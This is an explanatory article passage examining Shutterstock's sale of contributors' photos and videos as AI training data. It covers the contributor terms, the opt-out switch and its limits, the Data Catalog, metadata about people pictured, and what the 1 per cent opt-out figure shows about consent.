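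Complaints followed soon after the OpenAI deal became widely known. Nepori (2022), in *Shutterstock to sell images that are AI generated, not taken by photographers*, mentioned earlier criticism of Shutterstock for selling pictures and metadata to OpenAI but did not name the critics. The UK photographer who spoke to Artnet News found it "disappointing to know we have so little respect". Digital Camera World's *Got photos with Shutterstock?* reported Shutterstock's expanded work with Meta immediately after complaining that Adobe had used customers' files for AI without first asking them to opt in. PhotographyTalk objected in 2026 that Shutterstock had changed its terms retroactively and that contributors' work still goes into training by default.

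### What the terms allow

Shutterstock says Section 1a of its contributor terms covers the use of its existing library in datasets. When data licensing began, that section let Shutterstock use contributors' files "for any reasonable business purpose", including "to develop new features and products". It didn't mention AI training.

This wording was fairly new. The previous version, from April 2019, let Shutterstock reproduce, sublicense, sell and market the files, but its Section 1a had no phrase about new products. Shutterstock added that phrase on 5 February 2020. Because the company applies Section 1a to its existing library, the phrase also covers pictures that people uploaded years earlier under other terms. PhotographyTalk's charge of retroactive change is fair to that extent, although Shutterstock added the phrase about 17 months before it launched its datasets.

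Shutterstock has a good case that it had permission. The dataset was Shutterstock's product, though a critic could argue that DALL-E was OpenAI's and so not a new product of Shutterstock's. The phrase "any reasonable business purpose" is broader anyway. Section 1c also let the company license files to its customers under whatever licence agreements it made with them, and that right was already in the 2019 version. Murphy also took the terms to allow this new source of income. A court may never rule on the question, because the 2020 terms send the disputes they cover to arbitration.

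Accepting general terms is different from agreeing to a specific request. Suppose a photographer uploaded a picture of her kitchen in 2016, expecting it to appear in a magazine or an advertisement. If she had been asked in 2021 whether an AI developer could use the picture to train an image generator, she could have said no. Her acceptance of the general terms may give Shutterstock the right to license the picture, but it doesn't show how she would have answered.

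Photographers join an agency so that it will find buyers for them, and Shutterstock could hardly ask every contributor before every sale. It had less reason not to ask them once about a new kind of use, especially one that could produce competition for them. The 2019 terms named two special kinds of licence. One let customers reproduce a picture without limit, and the other allowed uses that might show a person in an offensive or unflattering way. Shutterstock included files in both by default, but contributors could at least read about them in the terms and opt out. Shutterstock added a similar setting for data licensing 18 months after the launch, which showed that an opt-out had been practical.

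The company also points to the notice it posted on a help page in July 2021. But contributors would see it only if they looked for it, and few would look up a line of business they had never heard of. That may be why the creators in Freethink's report seemingly knew nothing of the OpenAI sale. Shutterstock doesn't mention emailing contributors in its account of the launch.

Some contributors were still mistaken two years later. On 4 July 2023, one asked on Adobe's community forum whether Adobe might follow a big competitor that had started data licensing "a week ago". In the thread, *Data Licensing* (2023), they named Shutterstock and described the choice as whether to opt in. In fact, only a new way of accepting files for training had begun a week earlier.

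### What the opt-out does

Contributors can opt out with a switch on their account page. According to Shutterstock's *Can I control how my content is licensed?*, this switch is separate from the settings for ordinary sales, so a photographer can refuse data licensing and still sell pictures. Since August 2024, images and videos have had separate switches, so a contributor can license videos for training and withhold photographs. TurboSquid has its own opt-out for 3D artists. Adobe Stock contributors, however, cannot keep their files out of Firefly's training, as a poster complained in *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025).

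Shutterstock doesn't describe any way for contributors to opt out of only certain customers or purposes. The same opt-out switch covers photographs of road signs for a self-driving car and illustrations for an image generator. An illustrator who objects only to the generator has to give up income from both uses.

Opting out does not cancel licences that Shutterstock has already sold. Under the 2020 terms, licences for files that later leave the site remain in force "in perpetuity". If the same rule applies to datasets, a developer that bought one in 2021 can keep using a photograph in it after the creator opts out. Individual contracts may set shorter limits, but Shutterstock hasn't published them. On its help pages about data licensing and account settings, it doesn't explain whether customers must ever delete a contributor's files.

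Deleting a contributor's files would not change a model already trained on them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using all the pictures together, and the model usually holds no separate copy of a photograph that could be removed. The surest way to remove a photograph's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive. Shutterstock has not announced any such retraining.

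Murphy describes a similar limit on the opt-out for LAION-5B, an open database of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Removing a picture affects only later versions of the model. But creators can first use a service called Have I Been Trained? to search the database for their work. Murphy found one of his photographs there several times and decided to leave it in. Shutterstock contributors have no such search, so they must decide whether to opt out without knowing which of their files the company has already licensed.

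"Future datasets" is also slightly ambiguous. If a photographer opts out in the third year of OpenAI's six-year 2023 agreement, the phrase most naturally means that Shutterstock would leave her pictures out of any dataset it assembled for OpenAI after that. It is less clear whether Shutterstock could sell another customer a dataset it assembled before she opted out.

Closing an account doesn't seem to achieve more. Shutterstock's *How do I close my contributor account?* explains how the company deletes a former contributor's information, but not what happens to files in datasets it has already delivered. It suggests switching off every kind of licensing as an alternative. The account then stays open, and the contributor still receives any earnings once they reach the minimum payout. This looks safer for someone waiting for money from the fund.

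### The Data Catalog

Since 26 June 2023, Shutterstock has accepted some files solely for datasets, and it lists them in the Data Catalog section of the contributor's account. Shutterstock's *Content Publishing Standards and Policy Updates* describes this as a "new home" for content that the company used to reject. The company extended the arrangement to videos in the summer of 2024.

Under Shutterstock's *Photo and Video Quality Requirements*, a new photograph that meets every requirement becomes available for ordinary sale and, unless the contributor has opted out, for data licensing. A photograph that meets the legal and metadata requirements but has a quality fault, such as a tilted horizon, dust on the lens or a model's dirty fingernails, goes to data licensing only. Shutterstock still rejects files with legal problems, inadequate metadata or very serious quality faults.

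A blurred street photo may be worthless to a magazine but useful to a developer whose software must recognise streets in blurred pictures. The contributor also gets a chance to earn from a file that would otherwise have earned nothing. But a photographer who uploads a picture hoping to sell it may find that Shutterstock has accepted it only as training data. This seems to confuse people, since Shutterstock's contributor FAQ lists data licensing among the reasons approved images may be missing from a portfolio.

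The name "Data Catalog" could also mislead contributors. The catalog leaves out files on ordinary sale, which Shutterstock can still put in datasets, and anything the company licensed before June 2023. A contributor with 3,000 photographs on sale and an empty Data Catalog might wrongly conclude that none of them was available for training.

Contributors who have opted out don't see the catalog. Shutterstock still checks whether their rejected files would be suitable for training, marks the suitable ones and keeps the results. If a contributor later opts in, Shutterstock can offer those files to dataset customers.

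### What customers learn about the people pictured

Besides keywords and some locations, the metadata may include the age, gender and ethnicity of the people pictured, but not their names. Shutterstock takes some of this information from model releases, the forms people sign to allow commercial use of pictures of them. It says it never shares full releases with dataset customers.

Shutterstock has promised not to give dataset customers copies of releases, though its 2020 terms didn't require this. Those terms let the company give customers copies to deal with legal claims, or for any other reason it considered reasonable.

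Even without a name, however, a friend could recognise the person in a photograph, and perhaps face-recognition software could too. Shutterstock's main protection is its contract with customers, who may use the files only for training and must have security measures against unauthorised distribution. These measures may well work, but they depend on each customer keeping to the contract.

The people pictured have no opt-out setting of their own. A woman who signed a release in 2015 agreed to let the photographer license pictures of her, and the photographer now decides whether they go into datasets. If Shutterstock's general terms are weak evidence of what photographers think about AI training, an old release is even weaker evidence of what the people pictured think.

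### Does the 1 per cent figure show consent?

In November 2023, ten months after the opt-out began, Shutterstock said that only about 1 per cent of contributors had used it. Daniel Mandell, the company's head of data licensing and AI, gave the same figure to the technology site VentureBeat in December 2024, according to *Shutterstock creates first-ever ‘AI research license’*. Shutterstock hasn't explained how it counts contributors, or whether withholding only videos counts as opting out.

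On Murphy's 2023 figure of about two million contributors, 1 per cent is about 20,000 people. If their portfolios were average for the site, they withdrew about 1 per cent of its 615 million images. But if they had as many images as the photographers in the survey that PetaPixel reported, who averaged 6,343 each, they would have withdrawn about a fifth of the library.

Many contributors are probably satisfied. Some may like the idea of helping to build AI, and others may be glad of any extra money. One poster in the Adobe thread thought even a few cents from data could be worthwhile if they came in steadily.

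Inactive accounts could also explain much of the 1 per cent figure, because people who no longer log in won't change a setting. If only 200,000 of the two million contributors still used their accounts, and all 20,000 who opted out were among them, 10 per cent of active contributors would have opted out.

Another likely cause is that some contributors don't know about the setting. In July 2023, even the contributor who was interested enough to start a discussion about data licensing thought it was a week old. Less attentive contributors may never have heard of it, and PhotographyTalk complains that the switch is buried in the account settings.

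The same contributor disliked AI and did not want to help it get "smarter", but planned to wait three months and see what Shutterstock paid before opting out. They would rather opt out than accept something like $3. While they waited, the company would have counted them among the 99 per cent. Most photographers in the 2023 survey received so little that fear of losing income seems unlikely to keep many people from opting out for long, though it could matter to those with very large portfolios.

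PhotographyTalk also suggests that contributors may fear retaliation. It gives no example of Shutterstock punishing anyone for opting out, and the separate settings are designed not to affect ordinary sales. Still, the 2020 terms let the company close an account "for convenience", so they do not guarantee contributors protection from retaliation.

Others may think it is too late to opt out. A photographer who believes OpenAI already has her pictures has little to gain by withholding them from the next customer, and she would lose her share of the next fee. Some of the strongest objectors may have closed their accounts, in which case the figure probably no longer includes them.

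No published survey seems to have asked contributors which of these reasons applies to them. The 1 per cent figure is good evidence that the opt-out has not caused a mass withdrawal from data licensing, but weak evidence that the other 99 per cent agree. Shutterstock could make the figure more informative by publishing the opt-out rate among people who have recently uploaded files or logged in. An opt-in would measure agreement more clearly, because forgotten accounts would count as refusals, but it would almost certainly leave the company with far fewer files to sell.
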